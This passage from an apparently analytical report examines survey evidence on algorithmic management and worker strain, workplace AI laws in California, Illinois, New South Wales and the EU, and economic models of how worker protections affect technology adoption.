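Some surveys do cover freelancers. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 people in 15 EU countries who work entirely through online platforms. Eurofound defines these platforms as ones that pay for individual tasks or projects instead of offering continuous employment. According to its *Platform work*, most respondents were highly educated people selling skilled professional services, and few did microtasks, the tiny paid jobs often associated with fragmented work. Even so, WageIndicator's *Algorithmic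 control shapes platform work* (2026) reports that three-quarters experienced constant time tracking, two-thirds had their communications monitored and half had their screens watched. These people work on short engagements, which is one kind of fragmentation, but the results don't show how many of them do work that used to be part of a whole job.

The working day can fragment too. Union Syndicale's *Job Quality and Digitalisation*, a union paper, argues that scheduling software lets employers split a continuous day into short paid periods with unpaid gaps, and that such practices have spread from platforms to ordinary workplaces. It cites research in which workers describe their time as "atomised". The mechanism is plausible, and employers have an obvious motive, but the paper does not count the people affected. Measuring that would take a survey that asked the same people each year, including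 those who had left their jobs, how many kinds of task they did and how their paid hours were spread over the day.

### Most people like the AI they use themselves

The most-quoted positive findings come from the OECD. According to its project page, it surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries in early 2022. The OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* reports that four in five workers said AI had improved their performance, and three in five said it had made them enjoy work more. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT appeared, so the results concern an older generation of AI.

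Even so, the same workers reported more pressure. According to Silicon Republic, three-quarters thought AI had increased the pace of work their employers expected. The OECD found that among workers who said their employer collected data on them in connection with AI, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform because of the data collection. More than half in each sector worried about their privacy or about biased decisions.

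Newer surveys show the same pattern. In a Eurobarometer published in February 2025, 66% of EU employees thought AI and other recent digital technologies were benefiting their work, and 21% thought the opposite (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, *AI use at work*, 2025). In the same poll, 84% of Europeans wanted workplace AI to be carefully managed to protect privacy and ensure transparency (European Commission, 2025). In the AIM-WORK survey, 30% of workers had used AI for their job in the past year, and most of these users said it made their work easier.

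These answers don't contradict the findings on strain, because they concern software that workers use themselves, not software that employers use on them. The praise for AI also comes disproportionately from people whose jobs probably gave them more freedom to begin with. More than a third of white-collar workers in AIM-WORK used AI, compared with 6% of those in elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring.

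It is hard to tell from the European Central Bank's consumer survey whether AI helps workers or puts more pressure on them. In June 2026, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work with it, and 47% said the quality of their work was better, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Those who did more said, among other things, that tasks took less effort. But output per hour also rises when an employer raises the target, and once managers come to expect the extra work, a gain for the worker becomes work intensification. People who saw no increase most often mentioned the time they spent checking and correcting what the AI produced. Employers are more optimistic. In the Flash Eurobarometer, three-quarters of firms believed that AI and algorithmic management would improve job quality, but this was a forecast by the people who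 choose the software, not by those who work under it.

The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Its 1 December brief on the results, *The employment impact of AI*, covers jobs rather than the pace or stress of work. The OECD found no widespread displacement by AI, and few firms said it had played a major role in staff cuts. Workers still worried about job security, and the risk looked greater for people early in their careers, the low-skilled and those at large employers.

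### How a harmless tool could look harmful

The link between monitoring software and strain could arise solely because employers use the software more in high-pressure jobs. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employees have high-pressure jobs, such as answering complaints or picking orders in a warehouse, and 800 have calmer ones. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 20% of the second suffer from strain, whatever software their employer uses. If employers monitor half of the high-pressure jobs but only a tenth of the calmer ones, because calls and parcels are easy to count, then about 42% of monitored employees suffer from strain, compared with 25% of the others, even though the software has no effect on strain.

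Software then monitors 180 people, of whom 76 (42%) suffer from strain, compared with 204 (25%) of the 820 people without monitoring. A survey would show that strain is much more common among monitored workers, even though the monitoring in this example has no effect on anyone.

Researchers can deal with this by comparing people in similar jobs, which would remove the gap in the example. But they can adjust only for what the survey recorded. Two phone workers may share an occupation, a sector and a country, while one answers questions about tariffs and the other talks to people whose electricity the company has just cut off. If the employer monitors only the second worker's team, adjusting for occupation won't separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of the calls themselves.

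Eurofound's results give some reason to doubt that selection fully explains the link between monitoring and strain. Monitoring and task allocation are both most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and in the same three sectors. If bad jobs alone explained the link, task allocation should be tied to strain about as strongly as monitoring is, but it isn't. This is only suggestive, since the two practices may affect different people within those occupations.

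Eurofound and the Joint Research Centre each interviewed people only once, so their data can't show whether the software or the strain came first. A manager may buy monitoring software because an exhausted team keeps missing its targets. The surveys could also understate the strain that monitoring causes if the most exhausted workers resigned before they could be interviewed.

Workers also report both the monitoring and the stress themselves. They often don't know which software manages them, and a stressed employee may be more alert to signs of monitoring than a contented one doing the same job under the same system. That would strengthen the measured link between monitoring and stress even if employers treated the two the same.

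### Do consultation and national rules soften the harm?

Two findings bear more directly on whether laws would help. The OECD's paper on its 2022 surveys, *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), reported that training and worker consultation were both associated with better outcomes for workers. These associations may not be causal. As with works councils, employers who consult may be the ones who treat their staff better anyway, and workers who trust their boss may be more likely to remember having had a say. The finding also pools employers who chose to consult with those legally required to, whereas a new law would mainly affect employers who would rather not consult. An experiment can remove the first two problems, and Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite one that the OECD ran in three German firms.

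*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a Joint Research Centre paper based on AIM-WORK, also found that platformisation was linked to lost autonomy and more intense work almost exclusively in Central and Eastern European member states. In Western member states, platformised workers' jobs were generally no better or worse than others'. The paper attributes the contrast to labour market institutions, such as unions, collective agreements and employment law, and argues that they are key to preventing harm.

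If that is right, it is good evidence for the unions' case, and it would also mean that much of Western Europe already has the protection it needs. But the EU's east and west differ in more than their institutions. Wages are lower in the east, and manual and routine jobs, which the paper found more closely monitored, may be more common there. Employers may also buy different software. Ireland would be a useful test, because it has some of the EU's highest rates of algorithmic management but nothing like German codetermination. If Irish workers under such software do as well as German ones, works councils probably don't explain the difference between east and west.

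## Which demands have become law

Most laws on workplace AI are too new to have affected the workers in those surveys. When Eurofound and the Joint Research Centre did their interviews, the GDPR was the only major one employers had to follow in full. Illinois's rules took effect in January 2026, and California's will take effect in 2027. As of mid-2026, the main parts of New South Wales's law had not yet taken effect. EU employers must already follow some rules, but others take effect later or depend on national legislation.

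Most workplace AI laws regulate how an employer may use software against an individual worker, and very few give workers a say in whether the employer adopts it.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed four union-sponsored bills on 30 September 2026. The most important, SB 947, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It defines such a system as a process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. Calculators, databases and spam filters don't count.

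If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person has to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Supporters of the bill cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing website, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers and a fifth of those relied on it alone. If those figures are roughly right, only about one manager in eight does what the ban on sole reliance forbids, so most of the law's effect will have to come from the corroboration rule.

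That rule is weaker than it was in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) analysed a version that required an independent investigation by a human reviewer. The final text lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data "collected or used to produce" the score. A supervisor who listened to the phone worker's worst calls would meet this requirement. A supervisor who opened the dashboard and confirmed that her marks added up to the low score might meet it too.

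Even a light check would catch some errors. The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) describes a software developer in the state whose employer's system fired him because of an error in its data and locked him out of the office and his workstation. The company eventually corrected the mistake, but he lost three weeks' pay.

The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on a system, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the system used. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages, but CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that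 legislators removed this right. In return, once a case establishes that the employer used a system, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules.

A union can agree to waive the whole law in a contract if the contract does so explicitly and itself protects workers from algorithmic management. This gives unions something to trade in negotiations, and a strong union might get better protection than the law offers.

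SB 947 is the successor to SB 7, which Newsom vetoed on 13 October 2025, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements" that would burden firms using "even the most innocuous tools". SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about a system before using it on them, tell job applicants about systems used in hiring, and keep a list of every system in use. It would also have stopped employers from making customer ratings the only or main input to a system. SB 947 contains none of these rules. It gives workers a description of their data, whereas SB 7 would have given them a copy of 12 months of it. The new law is stricter in one respect, because it expressly forbids using a score that the reviewer cannot corroborate and SB 7 did not.

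Legislators narrowed the bill again after June. They removed independent contractors, whose accounts a platform can deactivate, and dropped a ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions to make decisions about them. Uber and Lyft were among the registered opponents of the June version. The final law still bans a few uses of these systems at any time, such as inferring an employee's race or disability, or breaking labour, safety or civil rights law. But its rules on corroboration, notice and data apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. SB 947 doesn't require the electricity company to tell anyone if it scores every call, ranks its staff and gives the best shifts to the top scorers.

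California's privacy regulations include part of what SB 7 would have required, and SB 947 leaves them in place. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act must notify people before using technology that replaces human decision-making on important matters, including dismissal. A company can avoid these rules by giving a person a real role in the decision.

SB 951 adds AI to an older law on mass layoffs. Employers with 75 or more people at a site must already give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more within 30 days. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer whose layoffs are wholly or substantially due to AI or other automation must now put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. The notice must also give the number, occupations and locations of the affected workers, the job functions the technology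 will take over, and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries each quarter.

The California Legislature's *SB 951* describes an earlier version that would have given affected workers first claim on other jobs with the employer and protected them from discharge without good cause during the notice period. Neither provision is in the law. The electricity company would not have to send a notice if it replaced 45 phone workers with a chatbot, or if it stopped hiring and let the call centre shrink as people left. For hiring freezes of this kind, the law requires only a state report by 1 January 2028, which may recommend a notice rule. The reports also depend on employers naming AI as the cause, which has already been a problem for New York State with a similar question on its layoff forms.

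The two surveillance laws are even narrower. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity (GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026)). An earlier draft would also have restricted facial recognition. The phone worker's employer could not use software to judge from her voice whether she was irritated. Software that flagged only the customer's anger, as the Taobao system did, would probably be legal, since the employer would not be using it on employees. Employers may still use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and it's unclear whether that allows a tool that detects a driver's stress.

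AB 1331 bans employers from monitoring staff in workplace bathrooms, with or without AI. Employees can usually leave tracking devices outside, although an employer may require them to carry a badge or alarm that contains no AI and doesn't record audio or video. An earlier draft would have covered locker rooms, break rooms and time off duty. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) also shows that the final law lets employers check devices for when a worker entered and left the bathroom. An employer could still know how long each visit took, and the length of breaks is much of what warehouse and call-centre workers complain about.

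None of the four laws binds employers yet. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. The other three set no start date, so they take effect on 1 January 2027 under the general rule that the law firm Wiley describes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

Newsom signed other bills that come closer to protecting jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions lists one that prohibits the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires public-school employees and contractors to be people. A third requires businesses to provide a human customer-service representative within 15 minutes of a request, which protects customers but also gives businesses a reason to keep some phone workers. The federation's list of bills signed that day does not include AB 1898, which would require 90 days' notice of new workplace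 AI.

### Illinois

Illinois amended its civil rights law, the Illinois Human Rights Act, in 2024 to cover workplace AI, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating based on a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age, in hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal or other conditions of employment. They also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for those characteristics, and they must notify workers when they use AI for any of these purposes. The amendments leave the details of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights.

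The Illinois law covers more decisions than SB 947's rules on corroboration and notice, because it applies to hiring and ordinary management as well as punishment. It also covers a system's discriminatory effects, so an employer can break it unintentionally. But it only prohibits discrimination. If call-scoring software treated every phone worker equally harshly, the employer could dismiss people based on their scores with no human check. New York City takes a similar approach to hiring tools by requiring bias audits.

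### New South Wales

New South Wales treats workplace AI as a safety hazard. Its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act became law on 18 February 2026, but its main duties did not start then. Only the parts needed to write guidelines and review the law did, according to the regulator, SafeWork NSW, in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*.

The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which is broad enough to include a plain scheduling program. Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that using such systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. When software allocates work, they must also consider the risks listed in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026): excessive or unreasonable workloads,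 performance metrics and surveillance, along with unlawful discrimination. The list covers pace and monitoring, the two features of management software that the European surveys most consistently link with strain.

The most contested part will let union officials with a safety entry permit require a business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital system if they suspect a breach of safety law. The officials must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) reports that legislators added the 48-hour minimum and the requirement for guidelines at the last minute. The original explanatory note to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) lists a maximum penalty for breaching the assistance duty of 607 penalty units for a company and 121 for an individual.

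SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* points out that permit holders could already inspect any system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. The new power is to require help, which matters because software is much harder to inspect than a forklift. With help, an official who could already look at a supervisor's screen might also see the settings that determine how many seconds the phone worker gets between calls.

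The inspection right was not in force in mid-2026, when SafeWork NSW was planning three rounds of consultation on the guidelines, ending with four to six weeks of public comment. The right and the remaining duties can't start until at least a month after SafeWork publishes the guidelines. According to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*, officials cannot use the power for a given class of workplace until guidelines cover it, so it may start in some industries before others. Employers still have obligations in the meantime, because the regulator considers the new general duty a clarification of one they already have.

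Australia may also get a national law. The prime minister has promised mandatory AI protections with a dedicated regulator, which the ACTU welcomed in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. The law's value to workers will depend on whether it includes the right to agreement that the ACTU wants.

### The European Union

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is the oldest of the EU's three relevant laws. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as dismissal. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. People can also obtain their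 data and, for these automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved.

The word "solely" is a weakness, because an employer can argue that a manager who approved the score's recommendation made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide. The ruling plausibly also applies to an employer that relies on its own software or a supplier's, but this is less certain because the case concerned a bank relying on an outside agency.

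The second law, the AI Act, treats AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit people, to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Employers using such systems must assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs, and inform affected workers and their representatives before use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, after the Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready. Affected people will also have a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, though in practice probably not until the same date.

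Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is similar to California's AB 1883 but came almost two years earlier. The Act also allows member states to pass laws more favourable to workers, so it does not limit what unions can win nationally.

The Platform Work Directive goes further than either, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. They must presume that a platform worker is an employee where the facts indicate direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Spain's Rider Law of 2021 had already introduced a presumption of employment for delivery riders. The directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. Platforms must tell workers what automated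 systems they use, and evaluate those systems' effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. Platforms that employ people must also inform and consult their representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially.

A directive binds governments, so workers generally can't enforce this one against a private company until their country has passed its own version. Any government that missed the deadline has left its platform workers waiting for that law.

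On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management that would give all workers similar protection. Parliament wants employers to inform and consult workers about such systems, and it wants humans to make decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay. The resolution has no legal force. Only the Commission can propose the directive, and it may decline if it gives its reasons.

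The Commission plans its own law, the Quality Jobs Act, which has no effect on employers yet. It began consulting unions and employers in December 2025 and scheduled a legislative proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the member states would have to approve the proposal, and if it were a directive, the member states would then have to pass national laws to implement it. Workers might not benefit until about 2030.

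### Washington's attempts to override the states

US states have passed AI laws partly because Congress has not, and several federal proposals would undo those laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump turned to an executive order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules. It listed areas this law should leave to the states, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure but not workplace protection. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026.

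Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order alone cannot do it. Congress has not passed a general override. On the day he signed the California bills, Newsom criticised Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that tech leaders had signed a voluntary accord with the president the day before to "self-police" AI development. The state laws therefore stand for now, though employers preparing for July 2027 have some reason to wait and see whether that changes.

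The wording of a state law could affect whether a federal statute overrides it. A statute that overrode "state AI laws" would probably apply to SB 947, which explicitly covers automated decisions. SB 951 might be safer, since it only adds lines to a layoff notice that employers must already send. Illinois's ban on discrimination would also be harder to challenge than its AI notice requirement, because discriminating without AI would remain illegal.

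### One dismissal under four sets of rules

Suppose the call-scoring software ranks the phone worker in the bottom 5% of her centre for three months, and the electricity company dismisses her mainly for that reason.

**In California,** SB 947 does not help her if this happens before July 2027. After that, a person must corroborate the decision, the company must send her the separate notice, and she can ask for the description of her data. She has no right to be heard or to appeal. Most Californian employees without a union contract work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. The company could dismiss her the same day on a manager's word alone, and these rules would not apply unless the score played a main part. If the company relied on the score and ignored every rule, the Labor Commissioner could fine it $500 for each violation and seek further remedies in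 court. Illinois law would also require the company to have notified her that it used AI, and she could bring a complaint if the scoring had a discriminatory effect, for example on people with foreign accents.

**In New South Wales,** the Act doesn't require a person to review the dismissal, even once all its provisions are in force. Her union could inspect the scoring system if it suspected that the targets or the monitoring endangered health, but an unfair sacking is not in itself a safety breach. Her main protection would be Australia's national law on unfair dismissal, which covers most private-sector employees after six months in the job, or a year at a small business. The Fair Work Commission would consider whether the company had a valid reason, told her what it was, gave her a chance to respond and warned her about her performance. A low score could be a valid reason, but a company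 that couldn't explain the score would find it hard to show that it was one. The unfair dismissal law may therefore protect her more than the new Act, although it doesn't mention AI.

**In an ordinary job in the EU,** Article 22 applies if the manager only clicked "approve". The company would then need one of the exceptions. Unless a law authorised the decision, it would also have to let her contest it before someone able to change it. The company could not easily rely on the exception for consent, because employees are seldom free to refuse. If the manager listened to her calls and reached his own view, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Either way, she can request her data, which the company must normally provide within a month, and challenge the dismissal under national law. In Germany, for example, the company must consult the works council, if there is one, before dismissing her. The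 AI Act will add duties on oversight and information from December 2027.

**On a platform in the EU,** suppose she takes the same calls as a freelancer through an app, and the platform closes her account. Where national law has implemented the directive, a human must make that decision. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and provide a contact person she can discuss it with. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her. These protections apply even if she is truly self-employed. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, she can also claim employee status and use national dismissal law.

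Freelancers end up with clearer rights against the software than employees do, an oddity the ETUC complained about. They also have less to lose in their bargain with the employer, since many have no guaranteed hours.

### The demands that legislators have left out

The demands that would cost employers the most are the least reflected in law. No new law in these places requires an employer to reach agreement with workers before adopting AI, and none gives workers a share of the gains. Job guarantees exist only for a few public-sector groups in California. SB 951, for example, began with rights to other jobs and protection from discharge, but ended up only adding lines to a form.

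The fear of being undercut would justify the reverse, since that argument is strongest for job security and the pace of work. California's legislators may have started with cheaper rules, such as human review, because they could get them past a governor who had already vetoed a broader bill. The table lists the demands roughly in order of how much law supports them, from most to least.

| Demand | Law so far | Main gap |
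|---|---|---|
| Human review of dismissal | EU platform directive; GDPR for fully automated decisions; California from July 2027 | Weak where a manager approves the score without much thought |
| Telling workers about the software | Illinois; GDPR; EU platform directive; AI Act from December 2027 | SB 947 requires notice only after the decision |
| Limits on surveillance | EU ban on emotion recognition; California's AB 1883 and AB 1331 from January 2027 | Continuous monitoring of ordinary work remains largely legal |
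| Employee status when work is split up | EU platform directive's presumption of employment | Little for freelancers outside platforms |
| Limits on pace and targets | New South Wales duties, not in force in mid-2026; warehouse quota laws in some US states | Few rules for offices and call centres |
| Consultation before adoption | EU platform directive; general EU and Australian consultation duties | Nothing in the California or Illinois laws |
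| Independent assessment before use | New York City's audits of hiring tools | Most other assessments are done by the firms themselves |
| Job guarantees | California State University faculty and public-school staff | Private-sector workers get at most a notice of layoffs |
| Agreement before adoption | No new law; Germany's older codetermination over monitoring technology | No equivalent in California, Illinois or New South Wales |
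| A share of the gains | None | Everything |

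## What economic theory predicts about worker protections and adoption

Employers say giving workers more power over AI would slow its adoption, and unions say it would make adoption go better. Economists have models that support each view, and another in which protections speed up the replacement of the workers they cover. Most of these models predate modern AI and describe machinery or management in general, so how well they apply depends on the tool and the law.

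### Hold-up

Hold-up is a firm's reluctance to invest because others may claim part of the return once it has spent the money. Suppose the electricity company can buy a system for 100 that will return 130. Once the company has paid, workers whose cooperation the system needs can bargain over the whole 130. If they get 40%, they take 52 and the company keeps 78, which is 22 less than it spent. A company that foresees this won't buy the system.

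Now suppose the two sides agree before the purchase to split only the surplus of 30, again with 40% for the workers. The workers get 12, and the company recovers its 100 and makes 18, so it invests.

| Case | Company | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can claim 40% of the return later, so the company doesn't invest | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides agree beforehand to split the surplus | 18 | 12 |
| Workers can claim only 20% of the return later, and the company invests | 4 | 26 |

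Workers in the last row have half the bargaining power and do best. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, proved a general version of this. Without a binding contract, any union power lowers investment. The union is worse off than under a binding contract if its power exceeds a critical level, and better off below that level. In the example, the critical level is a claim of about 23%, which leaves the company just enough to recover its 100. A union with modest power may therefore prefer to avoid committing itself, while a strong one gains from committing early.

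The result also depends on how much of its investment the company could recover. If it could resell the system for 60, it would get that much without a deal, leaving only 70 to bargain over. The workers would get 28 and the company 102, so investing would be just worthwhile. A company that rents call-scoring software by the month has little to lose beyond its setup costs, so hold-up is probably a bigger worry for an automated warehouse than for most office AI.

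Many of the laws that unions want don't create hold-up. A duty to give notice or have a person review dismissals adds to the cost of the system, but it gives workers no claim on the return. Codetermination comes closer to creating hold-up, although German works councils can't strike and normally can't negotiate pay. Even so, *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (Freeman and Lazear, 1995) cites interviews in which managers said German councils traded their legal rights, such as a say over the timing of holidays, for pay or benefits above the industry agreement.

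Hold-up need not reduce investment. In the model in *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?* (Roberts, 2009), firms also invest to show job-seekers that they are productive, and this incentive can outweigh hold-up unless workers' bargaining power is too high.

### When the agreement cannot be enforced

An advance agreement solves the problem only if the company believes it will last. If workers can reopen the terms once the system is running, they can ask for more, and the company faces the same problem again. Roberts points out that even a legally binding contract does little if it expires before the equipment wears out. This is a serious difficulty for a crane that lasts thirty years, but less so for software that the company will replace before the next round of bargaining.

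The two sides may also keep an agreement because they expect to deal with each other again. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) showed that employment agreements no court can enforce may still hold in a continuing relationship, provided the job creates a surplus for the two sides to share. The paper is about pay for performance, but the same reasoning applies here. Workers who break the deal gain 40 once and lose 12 on each later system that the company then declines to buy. They do better to keep their word if they expect four more such systems, but they have no reason to if they expect this one to replace them.

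The company's promises are just as easy to break. Once phone workers have shown a chatbot's developers how to handle difficult calls, the company could drop the job guarantee it gave in return. Freeman and Lazear describe how American firms set up their own works councils in the 1920s, which at their peak covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most firms abandoned the councils within a decade, and many cut wages and jobs when business worsened.

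A law that made advance agreements binding on both sides could therefore increase adoption and leave workers better off. American dockworkers on the West Coast made this kind of bargain over cargo machinery in 1960. The AI Implementation Agreements that Australian unions want could have the same effects if employers had to sign them before investing and unions could not reopen them at will. A law that let workers renegotiate at any time would recreate the hold-up problem.

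### Substitution

Protections may also make firms automate faster. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) set out this prediction alongside hold-up in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*. If worker representatives push up wages, machines become cheaper by comparison, and firms buy more of them. But higher wages also raise a firm's costs, so it sells less and needs fewer machines. Adoption rises only if the first effect is larger. Rules that make dismissal harder can also encourage automation, because they weaken one advantage of workers over machines, which is that a firm can adjust the number of workers when demand changes.

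This argument assumes that the technology can do the workers' jobs and that the firm is free to replace them. Much then depends on what triggers the cost. Suppose a phone worker costs 40 a year and a chatbot could handle her calls for 30, saving the company 50 over five years. If the law requires a year's severance pay for anyone whom AI displaces, the saving falls to 10. With two years' pay, which New Jersey's FAIR Act would give longer-serving public employees, replacing her loses money. A rule that makes every dismissal expensive, whatever the reason, also protects her, but it makes the company warier of hiring, so the company may use the chatbot instead of hiring the next person.

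Hold-up could also affect which tools a firm chooses. Phone workers who are given a transcription tool can still bargain for a share of the gains from it, but a chatbot that replaces them leaves few workers to bargain. Strong bargaining power after the purchase could therefore push a firm towards the tools that workers like least. According to Belloc and colleagues, Presidente similarly argued in 2020 that labour-friendly institutions encourage firms to buy industrial robots, particularly in industries where large sunk costs give workers the most leverage.

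### Voice

Freeman and Lazear make the main theoretical case for consultation. Workers know things that managers don't, such as which accents the transcription tool gets wrong, but they may keep quiet if they expect the company to use what they say against them, for instance by speeding up the work. They have more reason to be candid if a council has some say over how the company uses the information. A council that has seen the accounts can also confirm bad news to workers, who can't check it themselves and might otherwise refuse to work faster even when the alternative is closure. Codetermination over jobs can make workers feel more secure, which gives them more reason to learn skills that are useful only at that firm.

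The main drawback of consultation is delay, which nearly every manager interviewed complained about. Freeman and Lazear compare the choice to an American football team with thirty seconds left, which can stop to talk and run one play or skip the talk and run two. If the discussed play has a 50% chance of working, it is better than two undiscussed plays unless each of those has more than a 29% chance. Consultation can therefore be worthwhile even if it halves the number of attempts and doesn't quite double each attempt's chance of success. But if the company could have tried five AI tools in the time it took to consult on one, consultation would be worthwhile only if each of the five had less than about a 13% chance of working. It is never worthwhile if workers' knowledge makes no difference to the result.

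Freeman and Lazear argue that firms may not consult workers voluntarily, even when consultation is useful, because it changes how the gains are divided as well as their size. Suppose consultation raises the gain from a new system from 100 to 110 and the workers' share from 20 to 35. The company's share falls from 80 to 75, so it won't consult, although the two sides together would be better off. This makes the Australian unions' case for legislation more consistent, because involving workers could raise productivity and still leave a careful employer with less profit than a careless one.

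In the same model, workers would choose more power than is best for workers and firms combined. The best level lies between what each side would choose, and legislators have no easy way to find it. Freeman and Lazear think councils work best where industry-wide agreements already settle most of the pay, which limits the fight over how to divide the gains. They left open whether councils would work in the United States or Britain, where firms set pay individually and unions now want new rights.

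### Monitoring as a transfer

The discussion so far has assumed that the technology benefits the firm and its workers taken together. But an employer may also adopt a tool that makes workers lose more than the firm gains, because the firm profits by reducing their pay. Belloc and colleagues describe a line of economic work, dating to the 1970s, in which employers choose technology partly to weaken their workers' bargaining power.

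Suppose call-scoring software costs 10 per worker and raises output by 4, so a company that bought it only for the extra output would lose 6. Suppose it also lets the company cut pay by 12, because workers who know every call is scored are easier to discipline and in a weaker position to ask for more. The company then gains 6 and the workers lose 12, so together they are 6 worse off, before counting any extra stress. If lower pay led the company to hire more people, the new hires' gains would offset part of this loss.

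The workers would lose more from the software than the company would gain, so in principle they could pay the company not to buy it, but few could organise such a deal. If workers resigned, the company would have to raise pay again, so a rule matters most for those who can't easily leave.

The best rule would stop the transfer and leave the software legal. If a law or agreement kept the scores out of pay and discipline, the company wouldn't buy software that cost 10 and raised output by only 4. It would still buy the software if it raised output by 15, for example by helping with coaching. A ban would prevent both purchases. A rule on how scores are used is hard to enforce, though, because an employer can lower pay or raise targets without mentioning them.

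### Adopting faster than workers can adjust

Firms may also adopt useful technology too quickly. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes that AI eventually takes over a fixed amount of work and that only the speed varies. Retraining can return only a limited number of displaced workers to work each year. When displacement is faster, the queue for retraining grows, wages fall in the jobs that absorb retrained workers, and more people leave the labour force, for example through early retirement or disability benefits.

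Levy Yeyati calibrates the model mainly with American data and compares a 14.6-year transition with a 4.4-year one. At the reference capacity, the faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force from 8% to 26%. The faster transition is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by a further 7.2%, or by 12% if the calculation gives no value to the time of people who stop working. The paper's OECD-based scenarios put the gain between about 4% and 9%.

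The paper also explains why firms would not slow down by themselves. One more displacement at the peak costs 2.5 years of average earnings. About half of that falls on other people in the queue, whose retraining takes longer, and the employer has no reason to count their losses. A displacement five years later costs others only about a third as much, so a delay that looks wasteful to the firm can be worthwhile overall.

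These results rest on assumptions that nobody has measured well. The reference scenario assumes AI eventually takes over 35% of labour tasks; at 25%, the break-even gain falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. Retraining capacity is also assumed rather than estimated, and doubling it lowers the break-even gain to 3.4%. The main version also assumes that automation does not raise productivity in the jobs that absorb displaced workers. The OECD's 2026 surveys found no widespread displacement, so the queue has not yet formed. If it does, the argument supports more retraining places or a slower rollout rather than 60 or 90 days' notice, which would make little difference in a transition that lasts years.

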